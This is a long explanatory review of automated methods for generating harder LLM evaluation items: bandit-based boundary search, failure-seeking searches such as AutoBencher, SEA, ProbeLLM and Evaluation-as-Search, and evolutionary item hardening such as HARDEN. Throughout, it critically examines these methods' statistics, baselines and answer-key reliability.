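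An item that misses the band can still guide the search. With 40 trials, the band from 0.45 to 0.55 covers 18 to 22 passes, and an item with a true pass probability of exactly 0.5 lands there only 57% of the time. If it passes 16 times, the search doesn't save it, but the reward is still 0.8, whereas with an all-or-nothing reward it would count as a failure.

The reward also steers the search away from impossible items. If two constraints contradict each other and the compatibility check misses the conflict, every reply fails and the combination receives no reward.

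The reward formula 1 − 2|p − 0.5| also appears in model training. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes R-Zero, which uses it to reward questions that one model writes to train another. In R-Zero, however, p is the share of the second model's answers that match that model's most common answer. If half of the answers give the same wrong result and the rest give other wrong results, R-Zero gives the question the maximum reward, while Skill-Guided Boundary Search would give it 0 because no answer is correct.

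*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* calls this kind of reward an unreliable guide for teaching a model to use tools, because it reflects the model's uncertainty rather than whether the question needs a tool. Similarly, a test item's pass rate of 0.5 doesn't show whether the failures come from the constraint the tester cares about or from some accidental feature of the request.

### Two rounds worked through

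Suppose the search picks the request for an essay about renewable energy and adds one constraint, that the essay must contain the word "solar". It has tried neither before. All 14 replies pass, so the search rejects the item as too easy and the reward is 0. The request moves from Beta(0.3, 0.7) to Beta(0.3, 1.7), and its mean falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Because the item has only one constraint, that constraint gets the full result and makes the same move. The score for two constraints rises by 0.1.

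In a later round, the search picks a fresh request for a product description and adds two constraints: exactly three paragraphs and a length of 80 to 120 words. Six of the first 14 replies pass, so the search runs the other 26 trials, and 12 of those pass. The pass rate is 18/40, or 0.45, and the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. The search saves the item because its pass rate is just inside the band. The request's distribution becomes Beta(0.3 + 0.9, 0.7 + 0.1) = Beta(1.2, 0.8), which raises its mean from 0.3 to 0.6. The score for two constraints rises by 1.

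Each of the two constraints gets a credit of 0.9/2 = 0.45. Wang and colleagues don't make clear how this changes b. If a constraint follows the same rule as a request, with r/k in place of r, its distribution becomes Beta(0.75, 1.25) and its mean rises only to 0.375. If the search also divides the shortfall of 0.1 between the constraints, each distribution becomes Beta(0.75, 0.75) and its mean rises to 0.5. The first version penalises constraints for appearing together. A constraint that always appeared in groups of three could never get more than a third of a point per round, even if every such item had a pass rate of exactly 0.5.

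In either version, the two constraints get equal credit, even though the length limit may have caused every failure and the paragraph rule none. Thompson sampling can correct this over many rounds, as each constraint is paired with different ones. But the search keeps only one distribution per constraint, so it can't record that two constraints are easy separately but hard together.

### What the search can learn in 1,000 rounds

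The settings leave little room to learn which requests work well. Every round includes all 823 requests in the draw, and Beta(0.3, 0.7) places much of its weight close to 0 and 1. When 822 requests are still untried, about a dozen of them will draw a value above 0.99. A request that has just earned a reward of 0.9 has only about a 3% chance of drawing a value that high. Its chance of winning the next draw is about 0.18%, compared with 0.12% for each untried request. For most of its run, the search therefore chooses requests almost at random.

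A request that gets a reward of 0 has almost no chance of being picked again while many others remain untried. This is a flaw, because the essay about renewable energy might have become a boundary item with one more constraint. The standard bandit problem, as Russo and colleagues define it, assumes that each option's average reward stays fixed. Here, a request's reward depends on its constraints, and the number of constraints changes during the search. With 823 requests, losing a few dozen in the early rounds matters little, but a tester with only 20 would have to start with more constraints or let the low scores recover over time.

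The other two choices have fewer options, so the search can learn more about each one. A full search of 1,000 rounds, averaging two constraints per item, would use each of the 83 types about 24 times. The number of constraints has only four possible values, and every evaluated item updates their scores. Most of the benefit over random composition must therefore come from learning how many constraints to add and which ones tend to work.

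### The test on nine open-weight models

Wang and colleagues used the nine models on their reference panel as targets, one at a time. All nine have open weights, which anyone can download, and they range from 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each target and category, they searched for 50 items using only the target's replies.

The search selected these items because the target's pass rate on them was near 0.5, so that pass rate cannot show that the search succeeded. Wang and colleagues therefore ran all nine models on every item and estimated each item's difficulty with the Rasch formula, keeping the difficulties of the anchor items fixed. If the search has found the target's boundary, the formula's predicted pass probabilities for the target should average about 0.5.

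They also calculated the rank correlation between the nine models' abilities and the average difficulty of the items found for each. The correlation would be 1 if a stronger model always received harder items. The table shows both results and the typical error, meaning the root-mean-square difference between predicted and observed pass rates. "Masked" means that they estimated the difficulty of a target's items without using the target's own results on them.

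| | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Following constraints | Keeping to a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted pass probability, average of nine models | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Lowest and highest model | 0.47 to 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.39 to 0.54 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rank correlation, masked | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
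| Typical error | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Typical error, masked | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

In 29 of the 36 model-category pairs, the mean prediction was between 0.4 and 0.6. The rank correlations are also high. With nine models, a correlation of 0.97 is about what you would get by swapping two separate pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

The masked figures are the fairer test because they base an item's difficulty only on the other eight models. Without masking, the target's own pass rate of about 0.5 is one of the nine results that determine difficulty, which pulls the prediction towards 0.5. The rank correlations still range from 0.82 to 0.97 with masking, but some of that strength comes from the strongest and weakest models in each category. When Wang and colleagues also left those out, the masked correlation fell to 0.75 for following constraints and 0.68 for refusing harmful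 requests. These two figures are rough because only seven models were left.

A simpler check, which doesn't need the Rasch formula, ranks the models by pass rate on each model's own items. Most other models should fail an item that the strongest model passes half the time, so the strongest model should rank first on its own items. The weakest model should rank near the bottom on its own items, because the others find them easy. In the constraint category, the strongest model's median rank on its own items was first out of nine, and the weakest model's was eighth. This supports the claim that the search adapts to its target rather than just finding items of middling difficulty for everyone.

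The predictions are much less accurate for single items than on average. With 40 trials, sampling noise alone would produce an error of about 0.08, but the errors for individual models ranged from 0.14 to 0.34. In the constraint category, sampling noise accounts for only about an eighth of the average squared error. The rest comes mainly from the formula, which uses a single number for ability and so can't capture a model's particular strengths. A typical item with a predicted pass probability of 0.5 may therefore have an observed pass rate of 0.3 or 0.7.

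### Where the predictions missed

The largest misses were in the category of refusing harmful requests, where predictions averaged 0.83 for the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.71 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. Judging by the rest of the panel, the items were too easy for these two models.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Rasch formula, and another of their experiments gives this explanation some support. They hid a tenth of the anchor results and compared how well several formulas predicted them. The Rasch formula did best in three categories, but in the refusal category a formula with extra parameters for discrimination and guessing did better. If the Rasch formula is the cause, the search may have found true boundary items for both models, and the shared scale may have misplaced them.

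There was also a clear miss in the constraint category, where the average prediction for Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model, was 0.35. The items looked harder on the shared scale than they were for this model. When a model is at the top of the scale, all the other results come from weaker models, which may fail an item so often that their results only roughly indicate its difficulty.

### No comparison with random composition

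None of these results shows that the bandit finds boundary items faster than chance. Showing this would require comparing it with a search that combined requests and constraints at random, ran the same trials and counted the boundary items. Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison or say how many rounds their own searches took.

Wang and colleagues come closest when they compare the difficulty of items their search found with that of random items. They had composed 500 random items per category for the bank of anchor items, and from these they drew items with an average pass rate of 45% to 55% across the panel. In the constraint category, the random items they drew had an average difficulty of 0.07 logits, while the averages for the items the search found ranged from −1.13 logits for one target to 1.52 for another. They report that the averages for the nine targets varied 47 times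 as much as the random items' average did under resampling. That ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the average of 50 items from the same narrow range will hardly change from one sample to the next. The comparison shows that the search matches items to a target, but a random search that kept only items with a pass rate near 0.5 on that target would do so too.

The random items suggest that there is room for improvement. In the constraint category, only 183 of the 500 had a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8 on any of the nine models. Many of the rest were too easy or too hard for all nine, and about a quarter of the 500 had no constraints. For any single target model, the share with a pass rate between 0.45 and 0.55 must be much smaller than 183 in 500. But a random search that found one boundary item every 20 rounds on average would also collect 50 of them in about 1,000 rounds,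 the bandit search's limit.

### No frontier model among the targets

Wang and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models. Their largest target was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B, and the five further models they used to test the complete method had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The search needs only a model's replies, so a tester could run it on a frontier model through an API.

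The limit of three constraints could then become a problem. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.5 fell below a 50% pass rate only at the seventh constraint. The two sets of constraints differ, and some of the 83 types may be hard enough to make up for the smaller number. But if items with three constraints are consistently too easy, the tester would have to raise the limit or add harder constraints to the list.

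## The case for searching for outright failures

A company about to release a meeting assistant needs to know which questions the assistant gets wrong and why. Its developers learn more about what to fix from a whole class of questions the assistant gets wrong than from an item it passes half the time. Advocates of failure search therefore want to spend the budget on finding as many errors as possible and then sorting them into kinds, and they treat boundary items as secondary.

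Random testing would reach only a small fraction of what a model might get wrong. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a copy of English Wikipedia with 28.8 million paragraphs, and its 20,000 questions per model cover about 800 of those paragraphs. Failure searches assume that errors cluster, so they use each error to find others. They differ mainly in how they do this.

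### Searching over topics

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, search for weak topics rather than single items. Their system uses GPT-4 to write tests for other models. Given a broad subject such as history, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes five narrower topics, such as important events in World War II. It sees the topics tried so far and the target's accuracy on each, and its instructions ask for topics with low accuracy.
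2. A filter drops obscure topics. For factual subjects, the matching Wikipedia article must have at least 500,000 views.
3. GPT-4 writes 50 questions on each remaining topic, with reference material at hand.
4. The target answers them without that material, and its accuracy joins the record for the next round.
5. After eight rounds, the system scores every topic on the results of a whole group of models, picks the best one and writes a larger test on it.

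The final score is

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model in the group. Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those the system predicts from their results on older benchmarks. A topic therefore scores high on novelty when a normally strong model does badly on it. Gemini Pro, for example, ranked about sixth on existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the mass-production system named after Henry Ford.

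Li, Kaiyom and colleagues compare their new questions with tests written by people, including parts of MMLU. Overall, they report 22% greater difficulty and a 27% lower rank correlation with older results, at a cost of about $15 per run. In history, the best model got 44% of the new questions wrong, compared with 10% on the existing tests. The figure was 26% when GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing earlier accuracies, so the feedback helped. The improvements don't hold in every subject, although the researchers claim they do. On multilingual questions, the best model's error rate was 11%, against 61% on the existing test, and in mathematics the new questions separated the models less well than the old ones.

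### Following past errors

Song and colleagues' method, stochastic error ascent (SEA), starts with 40 random paragraphs spread over 13 Wikipedia categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, which gives 25 questions per paragraph. The rephrasing keeps one awkward wording from being mistaken for a gap in knowledge. If the target model gets more than half of the 25 wrong, the paragraph counts as a "source error".

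SEA then looks for similar text. A program turns each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for paragraphs with similar meaning. For each source error, SEA first narrows the search to similar articles, then finds the 50 closest paragraphs in them. It draws 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random for the next round. It also records which later paragraphs each source error led to, and drops a source error if the target's average error rate on those paragraphs falls below one half.

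Song and colleagues ran SEA on eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, and compared it with AutoBencher, using about 2,000 questions from each method per model. The models got 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's, a relative increase of 26.7%. Subject matter may explain part of the difference, because AutoBencher is meant to stay with widely read topics, whereas SEA looks for errors on any topic. One SEA question asks which art space showed Clare Kenny's "If I was a Rich Girl" in 2019, and few developers would delay a release because a model got that wrong.

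The second baseline was Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents tasks from its own knowledge and looks for surprising successes and failures. SEA found 40.7 times as many errors. But Song and colleagues counted failed paragraphs for SEA and failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

Song and colleagues also report that SEA's cost per error was 599 times lower than Automated Capability Discovery's and 9 times lower than AutoBencher's, but they don't show how they calculated either figure. The first is hard to reconcile with the rest of the comparison. If SEA and Automated Capability Discovery had the same budget, as they say, finding 40.7 times as many errors would make SEA's cost per error 40.7 times lower. For the difference to reach 599 times, Automated Capability Discovery would have had to cost about 15 times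 as much as SEA. SEA cost between $29 and $77 for 20,000 questions, depending on the target.

A test on four of the models is better evidence for SEA. The overall error rate kept climbing from round to round with SEA, but hardly rose when Song and colleagues replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones.

### Dividing a budget with tree search

A search that stays close to past errors may miss weaknesses elsewhere. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to divide the budget between new regions and known weak ones. The search grows a tree of options, tries one path at a time and records the result at every branching point along that path. Later tries favour the branches with good results.

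In ProbeLLM, each point in the tree is an item the target has already answered, and the search counts a failure as a good result. The tree has two main branches. In the broad branch, a language model is given typical items from the topics covered so far and writes one on a different topic. In the narrow branch, it varies an earlier item, for instance by swapping a name or a quantity. Both branches start from the same benchmark questions that the target has failed.

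To choose between options, the search gives each one the score

failure rate + β × sqrt(ln N / n),

where n is the number of trials under that option and N is the number under the point above it. This is a form of the upper-confidence-bound rule, and a larger β favours options with few trials.

Suppose that β is 1 and the search has run 20 trials, each on a new item:

| Branch | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
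|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Narrow | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

The broad branch has the lower failure rate but gets the next trial, because the search has used it so little. Suppose the target passes the new item. The broad branch now has 2 failures in 6 trials, and its score drops to 1.046, just below the narrow branch's 1.051. The following trial therefore goes to the narrow branch, where the search has to decide which of three starting questions to work on:

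| Starting question | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap years | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.22 |
| Unit conversion | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 1.66 |
| Train timetables | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

The search picks unit conversion. If the limit is three direct variants per question, that question has room for another, so the language model writes one. If the target fails the new variant, unit conversion has 2 failures in 3 trials, and the narrow branch has 10 in 16. Leap years already has three variants, so if the search had picked that question instead, it would have chosen among those variants by the same rule.

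Huang and colleagues tested ProbeLLM on 12 models, using GPT-5.2 to write 100 new items for each of five benchmarks. Failure rates ranged from 31%, for OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20b on language understanding, to 90%, for Llama-3.1-8B on Python problems. They also ran two earlier systems on Llama-3.1-8B, where ProbeLLM's failure rate averaged 80%. AutoDetect, which groups a model's poor answers into topics and writes harder questions on them, averaged 50%, and PAIR, which rewrites a prompt until the target fails, averaged 41%.

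That is a wide margin, but it comes from a single target, and PAIR was built to get models to break safety rules rather than to find wrong answers. The comparison also doesn't show how much the tree contributes, because ProbeLLM can run code and search the web while it writes an item. Huang and colleagues don't report a version that keeps these tools but picks branches and questions at random.

### Choosing the kind of reasoning to test

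*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) directs its search at kinds of reasoning. It tests a meeting assistant that gets a transcript and a question about it, using three types of GPT model as the assistant and GPT-5.2 for everything else.

In each round, a planner draws up ten plans based on the earlier questions, their scores and the failure rate for each kind of reasoning, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. It works without the transcript so that striking details don't skew its plans. A plan may try a neglected kind of reasoning, apply one that has exposed failures to another part of the meeting, or drop one that hasn't. A question writer with access to the transcript turns each plan into something a participant might naturally ask, and a check rejects questions that can't be answered from the transcript. A judge then scores the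 target's answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and 3 or less on either counts as a failure. The search runs for 20 rounds, producing up to 200 questions about one transcript.

On five transcripts, with three runs each, the full system found failures in 7.1% of its questions. "Random probing", the same system with a random choice of reasoning in place of the planner, found them in 2.9%. The headline figure of 2.5 times as many failures comes from this comparison. Khairy and colleagues also tried writing all 200 questions at once, with no feedback, and found failures in 4.5%. The full search found only about 1.6 times as many as that version, so some of the planner's advantage may come from GPT-5.2's prior knowledge of difficult questions.

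The search also seems to learn. The full and random versions found about the same number of failures in the first round, but by round 15 the full version had found 3.5 times as many. The bandit component, which gives each kind of reasoning an upper-confidence-bound score, mattered less. Without it the rate was 6.2%, close enough to the full version's rate that the difference could be chance.

Khairy and colleagues then ran the full system on 20 transcripts. It found failures in 5.2% of questions for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. They published 3,009 of the question-answer pairs as a benchmark called MeetingProbe. Only 1,047 of these are failures. The other 1,962 are good answers to questions that required demanding reasoning.

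### Where the correct answers come from

Failure searches also collect items with wrong reference answers. The main safeguard is to give the question writer or the judge either information that the target model lacks or a way to check the answer.

AutoBencher's question writer works from Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes Python code along with the question and uses the code's output as the answer. For other languages, it translates English questions and answers. Human raters found errors in 5% of the answers, with rates ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to about 7% in history and science.

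ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer, which the language model works out or checks by running code or searching the web. Five annotators judged 93.6% of these answers correct. The other 6.4% make up a larger share of a model's failures than of all items. For example, if a model fails 40% of all items, including every item with a wrong reference answer, then items with wrong reference answers make up 16% of its failures.

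SEA requires each answer to be in the source paragraph, and five students who checked 1,000 random questions found every answer there. Yet when Song and colleagues took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and asked them again with the source text in the prompt, it answered only 28.6% correctly. They conclude that the model relies on its memory over the text. But that score is very low for a reading exercise with four options, and faulty marking could also explain it. Faulty questions could too, although the students' check is evidence against that.

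Evaluation-as-Search has no reference answers. Instead, a judge reads the transcript and decides whether the reply is faithful and complete. On a test set of 90 answers, 85% of those the judge flagged were real failures, and it caught 81% of all failures. But two thirds of the answers in that set were deliberately weak or damaged. In the search itself, the judge flagged only about one in 20 of GPT-5.2-chat's answers. At that rate, if the judge wrongly flagged 2% of the good answers, those mistakes would make up more than a third of its flags.

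### From failures to failure modes

Wang and colleagues' objection, that such failures are hard to place on a shared scale, applies most clearly to items that every model fails. AutoBencher looks for low accuracy while it proposes topics, but its final score gives more weight to how well a topic separates the models. Suppose three models all score 0% on one topic, and 20%, 50% and 80% on another. Leaving novelty aside, the first topic gets 1 for difficulty and 0 for separation. The second gets 0.2 for difficulty and 10 × 0.2 for separation, a total of 2.2, so it ranks higher.

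A large collection of failures may also come from a single weakness. When Song and colleagues started SEA from random paragraphs without spreading them across the categories, many of the errors it found were about baseball, American football, soccer and Olympic sports, with others in music and transport projects. A developer who has already seen fifty failures on college football learns very little from another fifty.

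Advocates reply that the number of failure modes matters more than the number of failures. Huang and colleagues define a failure mode as a recurring pattern of failures that share a cause, so it reflects how the model fails as well as what the question is about. They suggest counting the failures in each mode only up to a cap. With a cap of 10, fifty failures in one mode score 10 points, while ten failures in each of five modes score 50. But ProbeLLM doesn't use this measure to steer its search. Its search tree gives a near-copy of an old failure the same credit as the first example of a new kind, and ProbeLLM sorts the failures into modes afterwards.

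To sort the failures, GPT-5.2 first describes how each wrong reply differs from the reference answer. A program embeds the question and this description together, and a clustering algorithm groups failures whose embeddings are close. A language model then describes each group's failure mode, using a few typical failures and some from the group's edge. Each edge failure is paired with a similar item that the target passed, which keeps the model from overstating how broad the weakness is.

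The groups made sense to people. Given four failures from one group and one from another, annotators picked out the odd one 93% of the time, and they rated the written descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5. But for the five models where Huang and colleagues report the figure, 32% to 51% of failures fitted no group. The descriptions can also fall short of their own definition. The group they single out for GPT-5.2 is described by a topic, hyperfine splitting (a detail of one kind of spectroscopy), rather than a way of failing.

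The meeting assistants provide a better example of a diagnosis. Khairy and colleagues sorted their failures into eight categories. The largest, at 27% of failures, was overconfident paraphrase, in which the assistant turns a vague remark into a firm claim. The mix of failures also differed by model. Invented action items made up 16% of failures for GPT-5.2-chat, but only 8% for GPT-4.1 and 10% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini more often credited a statement to the wrong speaker. A developer can act on this breakdown, whereas an ability estimate would only have shown that one assistant is better than another.

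Developers can also train on the failures. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of items the models had failed and items they had answered correctly. Both models improved on separate items of the kind they tended to fail, and their scores on ordinary benchmark questions held steady. Most of the gain came from the first 150 to 200 examples.

### Uneven transfer between models

Khairy and colleagues took the questions that one assistant had failed and gave them to the other two assistants and to two models from other companies. The table shows how often each model failed these questions.

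| Model answering | 177 questions found on GPT-5.2-chat | 349 questions found on GPT-4.1 | 523 questions found on GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | – | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51% | – | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54% | 53% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 52% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 62% |

Within the GPT family, the weaker models failed about half of the questions that the strongest model failed, but the strongest failed only 17% to 20% of the questions that the weaker ones failed. Khairy and colleagues explain that the strongest model fails only on subtle questions, which are hard for every model, while the weaker models also fail on easier ones. Even 17% is about three times the rate at which GPT-5.2-chat failed the questions in its own search, so the models' weaknesses partly overlap. All five models failed 124 of the 1,047 questions.

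The overall failure rates on MeetingProbe are a less reliable way to compare the models. The figures are consistent only if Khairy and colleagues counted each GPT model as failing every question found on it, without asking it those questions again. Half of the questions were found on GPT-4.1-mini, which has the highest failure rate, at 76% compared with 64% for Llama. On the questions found on the other two GPT models, the transfer rates imply that Llama did worse, failing about 66% compared with about 53% for GPT-4.1-mini.

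Failures also carried over from the stronger model to the weaker ones less often than one might expect. If GPT-5.2-chat reliably failed its 177 questions and the models differed only in ability, as in the Rasch model, the two weaker GPT models should have failed nearly all of them, but they failed about half. Some of the questions may touch on weaknesses peculiar to GPT-5.2-chat. It may have failed others by chance, because a single bad answer counted as a failure. Khairy and colleagues would have had to ask GPT-5.2-chat the questions again to tell these two explanations apart.

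## The case for evolving existing items into harder ones

A search that writes new questions also has to produce the correct answers, and any errors in those answers end up among the model failures it reports. Existing benchmark items usually come with correct answers, so advocates of evolutionary search start from them. They alter an item in a way that should not change its answer, keep the variants that the target model fails more often, and alter those again.

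Evolving existing items suits a tester whose items have become too easy. It needs no ranking by difficulty, unlike bisection, and no list of ready-made ingredients, unlike Skill-Guided Boundary Search. Each new item is paired with the one it evolved from, so the tester can compare their pass rates.

### Mutation, fitness and selection

The method takes its vocabulary from biology. A mutation is a change to one item, and crossover combines parts of two. Fitness is the score used to rank the resulting variants, such as the target's failure rate on each. Selection keeps the fittest variants as parents for the next generation. Some searches also keep an archive of earlier finds and favor variants that differ from them, to avoid ending up with near-copies of one item.

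Repeating the process helps because small changes can add up. Suppose one random change in ten makes an item noticeably harder. A tester who makes three changes at once will need about 1,000 rewrites on average to find one in which all three help, compared with about 30 if the tester makes one change at a time and keeps each one that helps. But the tester has to recognise each improvement, and with ten trials per variant the standard error of the pass rate can be as high as 0.16, which is enough to hide a small improvement.

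### One generation of HARDEN

Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *HARDEN*, apply the method to items from finance, medicine and law. They keep the reference answer y fixed and look for a new input x′ that minimises

s(x′) = (1/T) Σ Grade(reply t, y),

where the sum runs over T replies from the target model. This is simply the pass rate over T trials, and they set T to 10. A variant also has to meet four conditions:

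- It still contains the evidence needed to reach the original answer.
- It could plausibly occur in the field.
- The benchmark's own code can still process it.
- Its pass rate is above zero.

Before the search, a language model studies the items and lists eight to eleven "complexity axes", which are kinds of change that could make them harder. For FinQA, a set of questions about company reports, these include shortening the labels in a table, adding plausible extra rows, and mixing fiscal and calendar years. Another agent uses web sources to write a marking scheme for realism. A FinQA variant must score at least 4 out of 5 on each of four features, such as having a proper financial table.

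One generation then goes as follows:

1. Choose an axis for each of 11 variants. HARDEN favours axes that have already produced harder variants, but it also tries to use different ones.
2. Have the rewriting model, Claude Opus 4.8, write the 11 variants from the current parent.
3. Discard any variant that fails a check. Opus 4.8 also judges correctness and realism, giving three verdicts on each, and the majority decides.
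4. Run ten trials of the target model on each remaining variant, and discard any that it never passes.
5. Rank the variants and the parent by pass rate, and keep the five lowest.
6. Make the lowest of these the parent of the next generation.

After four generations, HARDEN returns the best variant if its pass rate is below the original's. Otherwise it returns the original.

Suppose the target passes the original item in 9 of 10 trials. The checks remove four of the 11 variants, leaving seven that the target passes 10, 9, 8, 8, 6, 6 and 0 times. HARDEN discards the variant with 0 passes and chooses between the two with 6. If the target gave the same wrong answer in all four failures on one variant, but two different wrong answers on the other, HARDEN picks the second because the target seems less certain there.

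Changes that look harmless can make an item harder. In one legal item, the target has to decide whether a confidentiality agreement requires the recipient to destroy or return some of the information when the agreement ends. The correct answer is that the agreement doesn't mention this. HARDEN added formal opening clauses and postal addresses, which are irrelevant to the question, and the pass rate of the largest target model fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

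### How much harder the items became

Kumaran and colleagues used 200 items from each of three benchmarks. In PubMedQA, a model answers a research question with yes, no or maybe, based on the abstract of a medical paper. In ContractNLI, it decides whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a claim. The targets were three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, with reasoning turned off. For comparison, the researchers also had Opus 4.8 rewrite each item just once, with or without web search, and kept the original if the rewrite failed a check.

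| Benchmark and model size | Original accuracy | One rewrite | One rewrite, web search | HARDEN | Items made harder, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, 35B | 71.6% | 69.8% | 68.5% | 49.4% | 126 |
| FinQA, 122B | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.0% | 59.6% | 101 |
| FinQA, 397B | 73.8% | 72.7% | 72.3% | 60.5% | 61 |
| PubMedQA, 35B | 76.1% | 80.2% | 81.9% | 50.4% | 121 |
| PubMedQA, 122B | 77.7% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 33.5% | 142 |
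| PubMedQA, 397B | 76.8% | 81.5% | 82.0% | 37.9% | 122 |
| ContractNLI, 35B | 70.5% | 70.5% | 71.3% | 53.8% | 95 |
| ContractNLI, 122B | 72.9% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 54.3% | 124 |
| ContractNLI, 397B | 71.4% | 71.5% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 62 |

HARDEN lowered the pass rate on 52.4% of the items, compared with 12.7% for single rewrites and 13.3% for single rewrites with web search. Kumaran and colleagues' abstract gives an average reduction of 22.7% relative to these baselines, but 22.7 is the average drop in percentage points from the original items. The difference from the baselines is 23 to 24 points.

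Single rewrites mostly lengthened or paraphrased the text. On PubMedQA, they even raised the target model's accuracy. The rewriting model received none of the target's responses, so it had no information about which of its changes made an item harder.

The comparison doesn't show how much evolution contributes. Each baseline had one attempt per item, while HARDEN had up to 44, at a much higher cost. A fairer baseline would rewrite the original 44 times independently and keep the variant with the lowest pass rate. More attempts also make it more likely that a variant scores low by chance. If the target passes an item 80% of the time, an exact copy will score 6 or less out of 10 about 12% of the time, and at least one of 44 copies nearly always will.

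Kumaran and colleagues conclude that HARDEN remains effective as the target model gets larger. The average fall in accuracy supports this, at 21.5, 25.2 and 21.2 points for the three sizes. But on FinQA, the number of items that HARDEN made harder halved between the smallest model and the largest.

### Harder or broken

The main objection to evolving items is that selection favors rewrites that break the item. If a rewrite changes the year in a financial question, the correct answer may change as well. Correct replies are then marked wrong against the original answer, and the search keeps the variant because it looks hard.

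The PubMedQA results give some reason to worry that some items' answer keys are no longer correct. On the items that HARDEN made harder, the accuracy of the two larger models fell from 92% and 95% to about 30%. Random guessing among three answers would score 33%. Selecting for low pass rates could produce this result by favoring abstracts that are misleading but sound, or by favoring abstracts that now support a different answer. Excluding variants with no passes offers little protection against wrong keys, because an item with a true pass probability of only 7% still has about an even chance of at least one pass in ten trials.

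*EvolMathEval* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even steeper fall. A program builds each mathematical word problem as a system of equations, working backwards from a chosen solution. Mutations add irrelevant equations, misleading hints or unrelated stories, and crossover makes one problem depend on the answer to another. The fitness score combines features of the text, such as the share without mathematical content, with a language model's rating of difficulty, and doesn't depend on whether the target model fails the item. Each feature's weight is based on how well it had predicted models' results. The difficulty rating received a negative weight, so problems that the language model rated as harder were, if anything, slightly easier.

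After one round of evolution, Wang, Liu and colleagues evolved the problems with low fitness again, and the score of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 fell from 54.29% to 0.00%. Broken items alone can't explain this, because DeepSeek-R1 still solved 80.95% of the new problems. Difficulty doesn't explain it well either, because DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than Kimi-K2 before the second round, at 31.25%, but still scored 10.84% after it. Kimi-K2 also scored 40.71% in another of their experiments with two rounds of evolution. Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect that Kimi-K2's training to use fewer tokens cut its reasoning short. A limit on reply length or a fault in reading its answers could also produce a score of exactly zero.

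Some of the items may still be flawed. An automatic check tests whether the text still contains all the original equations, and 99.3% of 300 problems passed, but the check doesn't cover the effect of the added sentences. In one example, the equations give 15 biscuits, 19 pens and 15 hats. An added sentence says that biscuits minus pens "might be greater than" hats plus three times the pens, but the two sides are −4 and 72. A solver can dismiss the sentence because of the word "might", but a solver that treats it as a condition will reach a contradiction. The new item therefore partly tests whether a model ignores bad information, which the original didn't.

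### Testing the checker against people

HARDEN relies on a correctness check to filter out broken items, and Kumaran and colleagues compared the check's results with human judgments. They showed participants with jobs in finance or health care 40 pairs of original and rewritten items from FinQA and PubMedQA. The check had accepted half of the rewrites and rejected the other half. Three participants judged each pair, and the majority accepted 39 of the 40 rewrites, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected.

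If the check is too strict, HARDEN throws away good variants, but the ones it returns are sound. If the participants overlooked errors, their approval of the accepted variants is also weak evidence. To investigate, two co-authors labelled 25 FinQA pairs, most with deliberate errors, and agreed on the labels for 21. The check matched 18 of these 21 labels (85.7%) and caught all ten of the deliberate errors that a language model had introduced, so it doesn't reject items indiscriminately.

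The checker missed two of the 17 broken items, one with a mismatched location and the other with a shifted time period. The second error is especially worrying because ambiguous time periods are one of the changes HARDEN is meant to introduce. The same model rewrites and checks the items, so if it misreads a detail while rewriting, it may miss the error when checking.

Even a small miss rate can matter when the search tries many variants. Suppose one in five variants is broken and the check misses 12% of those, roughly the miss rate in this small sample. With 44 variants per item, at least one broken variant would get through for about 65% of items, and HARDEN would have a good chance of returning it because of its low pass rate.

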